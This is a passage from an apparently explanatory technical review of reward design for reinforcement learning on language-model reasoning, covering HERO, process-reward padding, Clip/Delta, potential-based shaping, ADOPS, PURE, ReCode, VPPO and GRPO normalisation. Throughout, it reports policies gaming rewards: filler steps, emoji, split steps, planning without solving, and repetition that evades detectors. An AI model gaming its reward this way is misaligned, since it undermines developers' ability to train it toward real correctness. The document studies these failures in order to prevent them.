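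When the verifier accepts only one response, that response's score is both the minimum and the maximum of its set. Its position is 0, so it earns 0.95, the bottom of the band. A rare success on a hard problem therefore gets the same reward as the lowest-scored of many correct answers to an easy problem.

HERO is also meant to help correct responses that a strict rule rejects, but it can do little for them when the verifier accepts another response in the group. In a group of eight with a and b at 0.05, a single accepted response lifts the mean reward above 0.05, the highest reward a rejected response can get. A wrongly rejected response therefore still has a negative advantage, though less negative than that of lower-scored rejected responses. Its advantage can be positive only when the verifier rejects the whole group.

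### Results on two models

The team drew its problems from OpenMathReasoning, a public mathematics dataset, and built three training sets of 2,000 problems each, one easy to verify, one hard to verify, and one split evenly between the two kinds. A problem counted as easy to verify if a generated solution had passed the rule check, and as hard to verify if none had. The two policies were Qwen3-4B-Base and OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base, a weaker model from another family. Both first received supervised training on 2,000 correct solutions written by the base model. GRPO then sampled eight responses per problem for Qwen and 16 for OctoThinker, with AceMath-7B-RM as the reward model.

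The "easy tests" in the next table are four benchmarks that a rule can grade: MATH500, AMC, Minerva and Olympiad. The "hard tests" are the 250 problems in HardVerify-Math and about 750 questions filtered from the TextBookReasoning dataset. On the hard tests, a GPT-4-series model compared one answer per problem with the reference answer. All figures are average accuracies in percent.

| Policy and training data | Easy tests: verifier only | Easy tests: reward model only | Easy tests: HERO | Hard tests: verifier only | Hard tests: reward model only | Hard tests: HERO |
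|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, easy to verify | 58.3 | 56.4 | 62.0 | 57.1 | 54.6 | 66.3 |
| Qwen, hard to verify | 47.4 | 55.1 | 56.8 | 54.2 | 53.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen, mixed | 56.1 | 55.1 | 58.8 | 58.9 | 54.0 | 64.1 |
| OctoThinker, easy to verify | 37.6 | 38.1 | 40.1 | 30.3 | 28.7 | 32.6 |
| OctoThinker, hard to verify | 34.6 | 35.4 | 41.0 | 27.8 | 30.9 | 34.6 |
| OctoThinker, mixed | 35.4 | 35.6 | 40.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 | 33.2 |

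HERO's lead was largest when Qwen was trained on easy-to-verify problems, where it beat the verifier alone by 3.7 points on the easy tests and 9.2 on the hard ones. When Qwen was trained on hard-to-verify problems, HERO led the better baseline by only 1.7 and 2.3 points. Tao and colleagues attribute the smaller lead to the verifier rarely accepting a response on such problems, which leaves less signal to learn from. That explanation doesn't fit the results for OctoThinker, where HERO's lead over the better baseline was larger with hard-to-verify training data (5.6 and 3.7 points) than with easy-to-verify data (2.0 and 2.3).

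HERO also scored below a baseline on HardVerify-Math in two cases that the averages don't show. When trained on easy-to-verify data, OctoThinker scored 28.4 percent with HERO, 31.6 percent with the verifier alone and 29.6 percent with the reward model alone. HERO's average was still higher because it did much better on TextBookReasoning. When trained on hard-to-verify data, Qwen scored 59.0 percent with HERO and 59.2 percent with the reward model alone, which is effectively a tie.

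Small differences on HardVerify-Math mean little, because each problem is worth 0.4 points and, with one answer to each of 250 problems, the standard error of a score near 70 percent is about 3 points. The tables have no error bars, and the eight seeds behind the easy-test figures seem to be repeated sampling of answers, not repeated training runs. The tables also probably contain a copying error. For Qwen trained on the reward model alone, all four easy-test scores are identical to the decimal in the hard-to-verify and mixed rows, which two separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce.

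### Did the bands prevent reward hacking?

On easy-to-verify data, Qwen passed the check on 75 to 78 percent of its training responses after 300 steps with HERO, compared with about 63 percent when it trained on the verifier's verdict alone. If the policy were exploiting the reward model at the expense of correctness, that share should have fallen during training. With HERO, accuracy on MATH500 passed 80 percent by step 30 and later stayed around 84 to 86 percent, while the verifier-only run took all 300 steps to reach 80. Some of the gap may come from evaluation noise, since the two MATH500 curves start at 72.8 and 69.2 percent even though both runs began from the same model, but noise seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

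These results are good evidence that a narrowly confined score can help a policy satisfy the check, but weaker evidence that the bands stop reward hacking. Training with the reward model alone collapsed only on the hard-to-verify and mixed data, and for those Tao and colleagues published final scores for HERO but no training curves. HERO scored 80.0 percent on MATH500 after training on hard-to-verify data, but this is little evidence that the bands prevented hacking, since reward-model-only training scored almost the same in the main results. A HERO curve over the steps at which the reward model alone failed would show whether the bands prevent the collapse.

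Improving the check itself also recovers part of HERO's gain. The team trained Qwen using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-following model, as a yes-or-no verifier. With mixed training data, Qwen averaged 58.0 on the easy tests and 63.3 on the hard ones, 0.8 points behind HERO on each. With easy-to-verify training data, it trailed HERO by almost 4 points on each.

A much stronger verifier might do better still. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared verifiers on 168 answers on which OpenAI's o3 model and a rule-based checker disagreed. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B matched the true labels 95 percent of the time. The paper also describes training Qwen3-4B-Base with different verifiers and concludes that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to check. Neither team compared HERO with a verifier that strong.

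### Which parts of HERO matter?

Tao and colleagues then changed one part of HERO at a time, using Qwen and easy-to-verify training data. The second column of results below covers only HardVerify-Math, where full HERO scores 73.2, compared with its average of 66.3 over both hard tests.

| Variant | Easy-test average | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Full HERO, a and b at 0.05 | 62.0 | 73.2 |
| No graded scores | 59.4 | 62.2 |
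| Graded scores for accepted responses only | 60.3 | 65.2 |
| Graded scores for rejected responses only | 61.4 | 68.4 |
| Wider bands, 0.1 | 60.3 | 69.8 |
| Wider bands, 0.2 | 59.4 | 68.6 |
| Reward model with 72 billion parameters | 62.8 | 71.4 |
| No weighting of prompts | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| Weighted sum, weight 0.1 on the verdict | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Weighted sum, weight 0.5 on the verdict | 58.7 | 61.4 |
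| Weighted sum, weight 0.9 on the verdict | 55.9 | 60.4 |

The plain weighted sums did no better than the verifier alone, except at a weight of 0.5, where they led by 0.4 points on each measure. Tao and colleagues conclude that blending the two signals this way destabilises training. But the cause may just be a difference in scale, since they do not say whether they rescaled the scores before adding them. If they used raw scores, the reward model's score could have outweighed the verifier's verdict even when the verdict had a weight of 0.9. *Two is better than one* (2026) describes a similar problem with two internal signals, a vote among the model's answers and a measure of its confidence. When the team added the two and normalised only the sum, the confidence signal dominated the gradient by roughly a factor of ten and accuracy fell.

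A fairer baseline would squash the score to the range from 0 to 1 and add a tenth of it to the verdict. Its bands would be as wide as HERO's at 0.05, but it would not rescale accepted and rejected responses separately. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether HERO's separate rescaling helps or whether any sufficiently narrow score would work as well.

The best band width depended on the training data. On easy-to-verify problems, 0.05 was best, and at 0.2 the easy-test average was no higher than without graded scores. On mixed data, 0.1 was best, with 58.8 on the easy tests and 71.4 on HardVerify-Math, while at 0.05 the easy-test average was 56.4, about the same as the verifier alone. The main results use the best width for each dataset, as measured on the same benchmarks, which tilts them somewhat in HERO's favour. Even so, on easy-to-verify data every width beat the verifier alone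 on both measures. All three widths keep the bands far apart, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage a wider learned term would do.

Grading the rejected responses helped more than grading the accepted ones. Tao and colleagues suggest that wrong answers are wrong in many different ways, so ranking them carries more information. The two variants differ by only 3.2 points on HardVerify-Math, or eight problems, so this comparison is tentative. *Physics-R1* (2026) makes nearly the opposite recommendation. It describes training on physics problems with images and compares a plain 0-or-1 reward with a graded one that adds as much as 0.45 for things such as format and physical dimensions. The graded reward reordered 14.3 percent of the pairs of responses within groups, and 87 percent of those changes were among wrong answers. The paper treats such reordering as a route to reward hacking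 and recommends the plain reward. The two papers disagree about whether ranking wrong answers is useful, but both results may be right in their own settings. The extra terms in *Physics-R1* are hand-written checks, and their range is more than four times as wide as HERO's band on easy-to-verify data.

Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with one ten times larger raised the easy-test average by 0.8 points and lowered the HardVerify-Math score by 1.8, a drop smaller than that score's standard error. The team concludes that the gains come from HERO's formula and not from a bigger reward model. Another possible explanation is that a better reward model cannot help much when its scores are confined to such narrow bands.

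### The puzzle of the prompt weight

HERO has one more component, which multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a weight. The weight is meant to direct training towards prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely. If u is the standard deviation of the raw scores for one prompt and ū is its running average over prompts, the weight is

m = m_min + (m_max − m_min) σ( k(u − ū) )

The main text of the ICLR version sets m_min to 0.5, m_max to 2.0 and k to 5. Its appendix lists 0.4, 3.0 and 6 instead, without explanation. With the main-text values, a prompt gets a weight of 1.99 if its spread is one point above average and 0.51 if it is one point below, so the weight nearly reaches its limits within one point of the average.

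In standard GRPO, however, this weight should have almost no effect. Multiplying every reward in a group by m also multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by m, so it cancels:

(m Rᵢ − m × mean) / (m × standard deviation) = (Rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

The weight would matter if training didn't divide by the standard deviation, or if the team multiplied the finished advantages instead of the rewards. Dr. GRPO, a variant that *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) lists among recent changes to the algorithm, omits this division. The ICLR version calls the technique "advantage reweighting", but its equation multiplies the reward, and it doesn't state whether training divides by the standard deviation. The reported gains from the weight, 1.2 points on the easy tests and 3.8 on HardVerify-Math, therefore come either from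 an unreported implementation detail or from chance differences between runs. The case for the bands doesn't depend on the weight, because HERO without it still beat the verifier alone by 2.5 points on the easy tests and 8.4 on HardVerify-Math.

Another team found that weighting prompts had little effect on similar problems. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that several weighting schemes raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score on the MATH benchmark from 38 percent to between 53 and 56 percent. The team avoided Qwen models because earlier work had found that they improve on MATH even with random rewards, so a gain is hard to credit to any particular design. HERO's MATH500 results with Qwen call for the same caution. The OctoThinker results are more valuable for this reason, even though the gains there on easy-to-verify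 data are smaller.

### Rival designs from 2026

No independent team appears to have published a replication of HERO. Several 2026 papers combine a verdict with a graded score in other ways, and they show the advantages and disadvantages of HERO's choices.

*CTRL-RAG* (2026) uses the same min-max rescaling to train models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Its graded score measures how well the documents support an answer. Unlike HERO, it rescales the whole group's scores to between 0 and 1, then multiplies them by correctness. Wrong answers get zero reward, but so does a correct answer if it has the lowest score in the group. HERO avoids this by starting its upper band at 1 − b.

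*SLIC* (2026), which trains small language models to design analogue circuits, is closer to HERO because it compares the performance of working designs only with one another. It normalises validity over the whole group and simulated performance over only the designs that the simulator could measure, then combines the two advantages. It normalises performance only when at least two measured designs have different results, so a lone success is not placed at the bottom of a band. The graded signal comes from a circuit simulator, which is probably harder to exploit than a reward model.

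Some methods, such as *VeriGate* (2026), give the learned score less influence than HERO does. VeriGate uses the verifier's advantages alone whenever the verdicts in a group differ, and uses a process reward model only when the verifier rejects every response. It therefore does not rank accepted responses against each other, which in HERO's ablation was less useful than ranking rejected ones.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) gives the learned score more influence. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the policy's solutions from human ones, and multiplies the discriminator's output by the verifier's verdict. The paper compares this product with a plain sum on two programming tasks. The choice made little difference in bug fixing. In a number puzzle solved by writing code, the policy could easily learn tricks that satisfied the verifier, but the discriminator detected them.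 The product reduced the reward for these solutions to zero, whereas the sum left it positive. HERO's narrow upper band could not have reduced it to zero, because any response that passes the verifier earns at least 0.90, however low its learned score.

HERO's rescaling also has no absolute standard of quality, so the best accepted response always gets the top of the band, even when all the accepted responses are poor. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a reward that has such a standard, used to train an 8-billion-parameter model to follow instructions. A program checks whether a response meets the formal requirements, and a penalty applies if the reward model scores the response below a threshold for that prompt. The team tried several ways of setting the threshold. Using the average score of eight responses from a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, gave the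 most consistent improvement on ruIFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, but it requires eight responses from the larger model for each training prompt.

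## How can rewards for single reasoning steps be kept from paying for padding?

With a process reward model, training can credit the steps that helped instead of treating the whole response alike. But if every step adds to the reward, the policy can increase its total reward by writing extra steps that don't help solve the problem, even when each step's score is limited.

### Why longer solutions earn more

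Suppose a solution has n steps with scores s₁ to sₙ, each between 0 and 1, and a correct answer is worth 5. The simplest combined reward is a sum:

R = 5V + s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ

The learned part of the reward can be as large as n, the number of steps, so longer solutions can earn more. If a correct answer adds 5, a correct solution with five steps that each score 0.9 earns 9.5, while a wrong one with twelve such steps earns 10.8. Adding six filler steps with the same score to the correct solution would raise its reward by 5.4, which is more than the correct answer adds.

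Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind the 2022 scaling study, tested this sum with those weights in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems using PPO. Their process reward model learned from automatic labels. A larger model continued the solution eight times from each step, and the step counted as correct if any continuation reached the right answer. This rule probably makes padding easier to reward, since an empty step rarely stops a capable model from solving the problem.

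The table gives percent accuracy on the MATH benchmark's test set. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, while sampling draws from the model's full distribution. Training lasted five epochs, or passes through the data.

| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Correctness only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Correctness + whole-response reward model | 30.57 | 27.12 |
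| Correctness + summed step scores, epoch 1 | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Correctness + normalised step scores, epoch 2 | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Correctness + normalised step scores, epoch 5 | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Correctness + Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Correctness + Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Correctness + Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Training on the summed step scores reduced accuracy with greedy decoding to far below its starting level within one epoch, even though the reward still included 5 points for a correct answer. Normalising the scores delayed the drop but did not prevent it.

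One response, to a problem about finding the tenth term of a number sequence, shows what the policy had learned. It opened with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97 without containing any mathematics. Later steps were just an emoji or a single word, such as "ready" or "nothing", and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The total return was 146.42. Since no step can score above 1 and a correct answer adds only 5, the response must have had more than 140 steps.

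The whole-response reward model made almost no difference. Gao and colleagues suggest that a model trained to estimate correctness adds no information once a verifier checks correctness directly. The score also did no harm, which fits its narrow range of one fifth of the reward for a correct answer. HERO had better results with a larger reward model, so the finding may not apply to every whole-response score.

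In tests on artificially padded solutions, neither dividing the total reward by the number of steps nor subtracting a fixed penalty for each step reliably kept padding from being rewarded. With the per-step penalty, solutions padded with nonsense steps or copies of a middle step still received higher returns than the originals. When the padding repeated the last sentence often enough, both methods scored the padded solution above the original.

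Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found that policies exploit such averages during training. Their process reward model writes a judgement of each step and then a verdict on the whole solution, and they used this learned verdict in place of the verifier. In one version, the share of steps judged correct made up 40 percent of the reward. The policy split simple operations into many tiny steps, which raises the share whenever the solution contains a mistake. For example, adding fifteen trivial correct steps to a solution with four correct steps out of five raises the share from 80 to 95 percent. This version had the lowest test accuracy of the four they compared. In another version, which divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the policy wrote the whole solution as a single step.

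### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs that change the step scores before adding them up. *Clip* subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero:

cₖ = min(sₖ − η, 0)

*Delta* gives each step the difference between its own score and the next one's, with special rules for the last two steps:

dₖ = sₖ − sₖ₊₁ for k < n − 1, dₙ₋₁ = sₙ₋₁, dₙ = 0

The sum of these differences telescopes, because each score after the first appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign:

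(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + … + (sₙ₋₂ − sₙ₋₁) + sₙ₋₁ = s₁

In the invented five-step solution below, the third step is weak. The last row adds ten empty steps that score 0.2 each.

| Step | Score | Clip, η = 0.8 | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.60 | −0.20 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4.20 | −0.20 | 0.95 |
| Total with ten empty steps | 6.20 | −6.20 | 0.95 |

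Under Clip, padding can never raise the total reward, but filler that scores above the threshold doesn't lower it either. For example, copying an earlier correct step that scored 0.95 would leave the total unchanged. Clip also doesn't limit the total penalty. With η = 0.8, a correct solution with seven steps that score 0 loses 5.6, more than the reward for its answer. Clip therefore tends to favour short solutions and steps that easily get high scores from the reward model.

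Delta's total depends on the learned scores only through s₁, so it still rewards an opening step that the process reward model scores highly. With the weights above, that term can change the total by at most 1, against 5 for a correct answer. However, the credit each step receives during training can still encourage padding. PPO credits a step with the rewards from that point onward, and Gao and colleagues prove that under Delta this credit equals the step's own score plus the reward for correctness. The final step gets only the reward for correctness. So if the policy could state its answer and stop, but first writes a filler step that scores 0.9, the filler step gets 0.9 more credit than stating the answer would have. This happens because Delta subtracts a step's score from the reward of the step before it, and PPO leaves that earlier reward out of the later step's credit.

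Applying Clip first removes this incentive because clipped scores are never positive, so adding a filler step can at best score the same as finishing. This may be why the combination had the highest greedy accuracy in the table. Its lead over Delta alone was only 0.76 points, though, and with 5,000 test problems each figure has a standard error of about 0.65 points.

The team then trained six models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, each once with the combination and once with correctness alone. On MATH with greedy decoding, the combination scored 0.2 to 0.9 points higher for five models and 0.4 points lower for one. With sampled answers, it scored 0.4 to 1.8 points higher for all six. Clip and Delta therefore prevented the collapse, but adding the process reward model improved results only slightly over correctness alone.

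### Adding step rewards without changing the best policy

Potential-based shaping removes the learned scores from the total altogether. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave every state a number called its *potential*, Φ, and rewarded each move for the change in potential:

F = γ Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1, but training on reasoning usually sets it to 1. In a reasoning chain, the state is the prompt plus the steps written so far. Φ can be any function of that text, including the score a process reward model gives the latest step.

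Let x₀ be the prompt and xₖ the text after k steps. With γ = 1, the added rewards sum to

[Φ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + [Φ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)] + … + [Φ(xₙ) − Φ(xₙ₋₁)] = Φ(xₙ) − Φ(x₀)

If every finished solution has a potential of zero, the sum reduces to −Φ(x₀). This depends only on the prompt, so every response to the prompt receives the same addition. The width is therefore zero, and a policy that was best under the original reward is still best. With γ below 1, the reward for the k-th step is multiplied by γ^(k−1) and the sum becomes γⁿ Φ(xₙ) − Φ(x₀), which still equals −Φ(x₀) because Φ(xₙ) is zero.

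If the prompt and the finished solution both have a potential of zero, the steps in the five-step example receive 0.95, −0.05, −0.30, 0.25 and −0.85, which sum to zero. The weak third step loses 0.30 because it lowers the potential. Delta instead gives 0.30 to the second step because the step after it is worse.

The proof requires that the potential depend only on the text so far, that the shaping term use the same discount factor as training, and that every response, including any cut off by the length limit, end in a state with zero potential. If the final potential is instead the last step's score, sₙ, the total becomes sₙ − Φ(x₀), and the policy can increase its reward by ending with a sentence that the reward model scores highly.

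The guarantee covers only rewards based on changes in a potential. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests using the share of valid steps as the potential and concludes that the theorem makes process reward models a principled source of frequent rewards. That is true if training adds only the changes in this share to the reward and resets the potential to zero at the end. A reward that adds up the step scores has no such protection, as the 146.42-point response shows.

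### Subtracting the mean, and the ADOPS correction

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues adapt two later forms of potential-based shaping to language models in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (2026), an extended abstract at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents.

The first subtracts the response's mean step score from each of its scores:

fₖ = sₖ − (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n

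In the five-step example, the mean is 0.84, and the steps receive 0.11, 0.06, −0.24, 0.01 and 0.06. These add up to zero, as they would for any solution of any length, so padding cannot change the total. This guarantee applies to the ranking of complete responses. However, the mean includes the scores of later steps, so an algorithm that credits a step only with the rewards after it can still favour steps that raise the mean, much as it can under Delta.

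The second adaptation, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), changes the total only when it would upset the ranking. Here a correct answer is worth 1. Let T be the sum of a response's step scores from some point onward, B the sum that the best policy would obtain from the same point (or zero if that is negative), and ε a small positive number. The correction works as follows:

correct answer: replace T with B if T is below B

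wrong answer: replace T with 1 + B − ε if T is above that value

A correct response then earns at least 1 + B, and a wrong one at most 1 + B − ε. If B is 4.2, for example, a padded wrong solution whose step scores sum to 12 earns just under 5.2, while every correct solution earns at least 5.2.

ADOPS leaves more room for exploitation than mean subtraction. Padding a wrong solution still raises its reward up to a cap, which is almost as high as the reward for a correct solution. As with the Qwen2.5-Math formula, a policy that can't find the correct answer to every problem could gain by padding its wrong solutions, even if its success rate fell somewhat. Under mean subtraction, padding can't raise the total reward, because each response receives exactly 1 or 0.

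Forbes and colleagues compared the methods on VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 prompts, with every step labeled 1 (good) or −1 (poor). They added the step rewards to the reward for a correct answer and found the highest total for each prompt. The table gives two kinds of error as percentages of all solutions.

| Step reward | Wrong but ranked best | Correct but not ranked best |
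|---|---|---|
| Original labels, summed | 3.2 | 44.8 |
| Delta | 13.5 | 0.6 |
| Mean subtracted | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ADOPS | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Among the solutions that ranked best, about 21 percent were wrong with Delta and 30 percent with the original labels. Delta's 13.5 percent looks worse than the original labels' 3.2 percent, but Delta also produces many more ties for first place.

Delta's errors also depend on the size of the reward for a correct answer. In this analysis, the first step's label could change the total by 2, twice the reward for a correct answer. In the training runs of Gao and colleagues, the first score could change the total by at most 1 and a correct answer earned 5, so no wrong response could score higher than a correct one. The 13.5 percent figure therefore shows the risk of giving the verdict too little weight, but it does not measure Delta's performance in those runs.

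The zeros for mean subtraction follow from the algebra, because the step rewards cancel in every solution. Forbes and colleagues analysed stored solutions and reported no training run, so the abstract doesn't show whether either adaptation makes training faster or more stable.

### What the guarantee costs

Potential-based shaping and mean subtraction give the same total reward to a correct solution with sound reasoning and to one with two mistakes that cancel out. A designer might want the first to score higher, but a method that prevents the step scores from changing which policy is best also prevents them from ranking one correct answer above another. In the VersaPRM analysis, much of the 44.8 percent under the original labels may reflect such rankings, because a correct solution can rank below another correct one that has more good steps.

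Step scores can still speed up learning. Under potential-based shaping, the rewards from step k onward add up to the reward for the answer minus Φ(xₖ₋₁), the potential just before that step. If the potential is a good estimate of the chance of success, a correct answer after a poor start earns more credit than one after a good start. This makes the learning signal less noisy without changing the goal, but only if the training algorithm credits steps separately. Plain GRPO gives the whole response a single advantage, and shaping adds the same amount to every response's total, so the addition cancels out.

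Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) provide evidence of such a speed-up in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, though they studied robots rather than language models. They trained a classifier to distinguish actions in successful attempts from those in failed ones and used its output as an extra reward at each step. This roughly halved the training needed to fine-tune a large robot-control model. They also prove that any policy that maximises the combined reward also maximises success, if each action has a predictable result and the extra reward comes from exact counts of past situations. Writing text meets the first condition, since adding a given step to a prompt always produces the same longer text. But exact counts would be of little use because a language model rarely writes the same long passage twice, and the proof doesn't cover errors made by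 a classifier used instead.

### Counting the reasoning score only when the tests pass

A designer who wants to favour well-reasoned correct answers has to let the learned score affect the total. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, do this with a gate. They train models to reason about a programming problem and then write a program. A reward model gives the reasoning one score q between 0 and 1, and the reward is

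R = F + V + Vq

where F is 1 if the response has the required format, and V is 1 only if the program passes every test.

To train the reward model, the team had a language model write a piece of reasoning and then produce better and worse versions of it, for instance by removing redundant steps or inserting a factual error. The reward model learned to rank these versions. It scores the reasoning as a whole, so adding steps does not automatically raise the score. A gate alone would not prevent padding, because if q were a sum of step scores, adding filler could still raise the reward of every correct solution.

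Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct averaged 50.4 percent accuracy across several programming benchmarks before reinforcement learning, 54.9 percent after training on outcomes alone, and 58.5 percent after training with the gated reasoning score. On LiveCodeBench, one of these benchmarks, the model trained with the gated score wrote 23.4 percent fewer tokens than the one trained on outcomes alone, so the higher accuracy did not come from longer reasoning.

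Fan and colleagues also removed the gate and added q to the reward. The reasoning score rose to nearly 1 within 50 steps, while performance on LiveCodeBench stagnated. Since q cannot exceed 1, no wrong program could earn more than a correct one in the same format, but the policy still raised its reasoning score without improving its programs. Replacing the gate with the share of tests passed worked better than plain addition, though not as well as the strict gate.

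The method also helped in mathematics, although the reward model was trained only on reasoning about code. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy, the average over three benchmarks rose from 48.0 percent with outcome rewards to 51.5 percent with the gated score. MATH500 was unchanged at 83.0 percent, and the largest gain, on AIME 2024, was two more problems solved out of 30.

### Scoring a chain by its weakest step

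Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, keep the step scores but replace their sum with the minimum. Their method, PURE, trains the policy to maximise

E[ min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) ]

In the five-step example, the solution's reward is 0.60, the score of its weakest step. Adding filler that scores 0.9 leaves the reward unchanged, and adding filler that scores 0.2 lowers it to 0.2. The weakest step and all the steps before it receive the minimum score as credit, while later steps receive none.

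In practice, PURE approximates the minimum with a weighted average that gives low scores the most weight:

weight of step k = e^(−sₖ/T) / (e^(−s₁/T) + … + e^(−sₙ/T))

Each step's reward is its weight times its score. As T approaches zero, the total approaches the lowest step score. At T = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the example's total is about 0.65 instead of 0.60. Adding ten filler steps that each score 0.9 would raise it to about 0.72, so the approximation still rewards padding slightly. This effect vanishes when the weakest step scores far below the rest, and the total can never exceed the highest step score.

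The team trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset of human judgments of individual steps, and used about 8,000 mathematics problems for reinforcement learning. They compared three rewards: verified answers alone, step scores alone, and step scores with verified answers for a tenth of the problems. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on five benchmarks for the best checkpoint from each run.

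| Policy | Before training | Verified answers only | Weakest step only | Weakest step + 10% verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

When the team summed the scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B instead of using the weakest-step rule, training collapsed at training step 25, with or without the verified answers. By training step 80, average accuracy was around 30 percent, well below the starting point. The process reward model had given higher scores to reasoning steps that planned the solution than to those that carried it out, so the policy learned to plan without solving anything. With the weakest-step rule, the model reached a given accuracy on MATH500 in about 30 percent as many training steps as with verified answers alone.

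Almost all of the mixed reward's 5-point lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from nine additional correct answers on AMC23, a test of 40 problems. On the other four benchmarks, the average lead is 0.6 points. The results for the two other models are stronger evidence for the method, since their leads on those four benchmarks are about 3.5 points each.

Using the minimum encourages responses that are too short, because fewer steps mean fewer chances of a low score. With step scores alone, reward hacking appeared at around training step 270, when the policy began to write irrelevant phrases such as "Thank you" or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it can give a harmless opening a good score even if no solution follows. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) likewise report that policies trained only on step scores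 reached scores above 0.9 while their accuracy stayed below 4 percent.

Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this collapse, but it did not always prevent repetition. In another run with both signals, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, and training collapsed at step 365. Just before that, the policy had started to produce long, repetitive responses that the verifier accepted, and this behavior spread within five updates. Giving such responses zero reward helped little, because the policy found forms of repetition that the detector missed. A check on the final answer cannot distinguish a concise correct solution from one full of repetition, and the process reward model's training data had not included such repetition.

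### Using step scores only to find the first error

Some newer methods use the process reward model for a narrower task. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces VPPO, which uses the model only to locate the first mistake in a failed solution. A correct solution receives a reward of 1. In a failed one, the steps before the mistake receive α, a fixed number between 0 and 1, and everything from the mistake onward receives 0. VPPO subtracts the group's average from these rewards but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

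Failed solutions often contain useful steps. In a sample of 3,000 incorrect responses, 88 percent had at least one correct step, and on average the first 34 percent of the steps were correct. On eight of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, all 32 sampled answers were wrong, but the model found the correct answer when it continued from the correct beginning of one of them.

Under VPPO, twenty true but useless steps before a mistake receive the same α as two useful ones, so adding steps doesn't add reward. Training can still reinforce padding, because it makes every token before the mistake more likely when α is above the group's average. A policy could learn to begin with safe, obvious statements that the process reward model will not mark as errors. Liu and colleagues report that VPPO outperformed both outcome-only training and two earlier methods that use step scores.

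*BoT-GRPO* (2026) applies a similar rule in mathematics and gives every step after the first error a score of zero. Its design guidelines also require bounded rewards in which the outcome counts most.

Another option is to penalise repetition directly. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes how policies tend to repeat early steps known to earn partial credit. In its calculus example, the correct answer earns 1 regardless of the steps, so repetition gains nothing once the answer is right. A known near miss earns 0.6, and any other wrong answer earns a score from the process reward model. If that model detects a loop in a wrong solution, the reward falls by 0.3. The penalty therefore depends on the same learned model that awarded the partial credit.

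## Does the cap survive the normalisation inside the training algorithm?

Narrow bands limit how much a learned score can change a response's reward, but GRPO divides the mean-centred rewards by the group's standard deviation before it updates the policy. If every response to a prompt gets the same verdict, this division can turn a tiny difference in reward into a full-sized update, so capping the reward does not always limit the learned score's effect on the policy.

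### Two groups of four

Suppose a policy writes four responses to each of two problems, and rejected responses receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, as in HERO's narrower bands. The verifier rejects all four responses to the first problem and accepts one response to the second.

| Group | Rewards | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rejected | −0.05, −0.02, 0.01, 0.05 | 0.037 | −1.28, −0.47, 0.34, 1.42 |
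| One accepted | 0.95, −0.05, 0, 0.05 | 0.413 | 1.73, −0.70, −0.58, −0.45 |

In both groups, the highest and lowest rewards among the rejected responses differ by 0.1. Normalisation turns this difference into an advantage gap of 2.70 when the verifier rejects every response, but only 0.24 when it accepts one.

The width of the band has no effect on the advantages in the all-rejected group, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to it. Making the band ten times as wide would give rewards of −0.5, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.5 but exactly the same advantages. In the other group, the verifier's verdict largely determines the advantages. The verdict alone would give advantages of 1.73 for the accepted response and −0.58 for the rest, and the learned score changes these by at most about 0.12.

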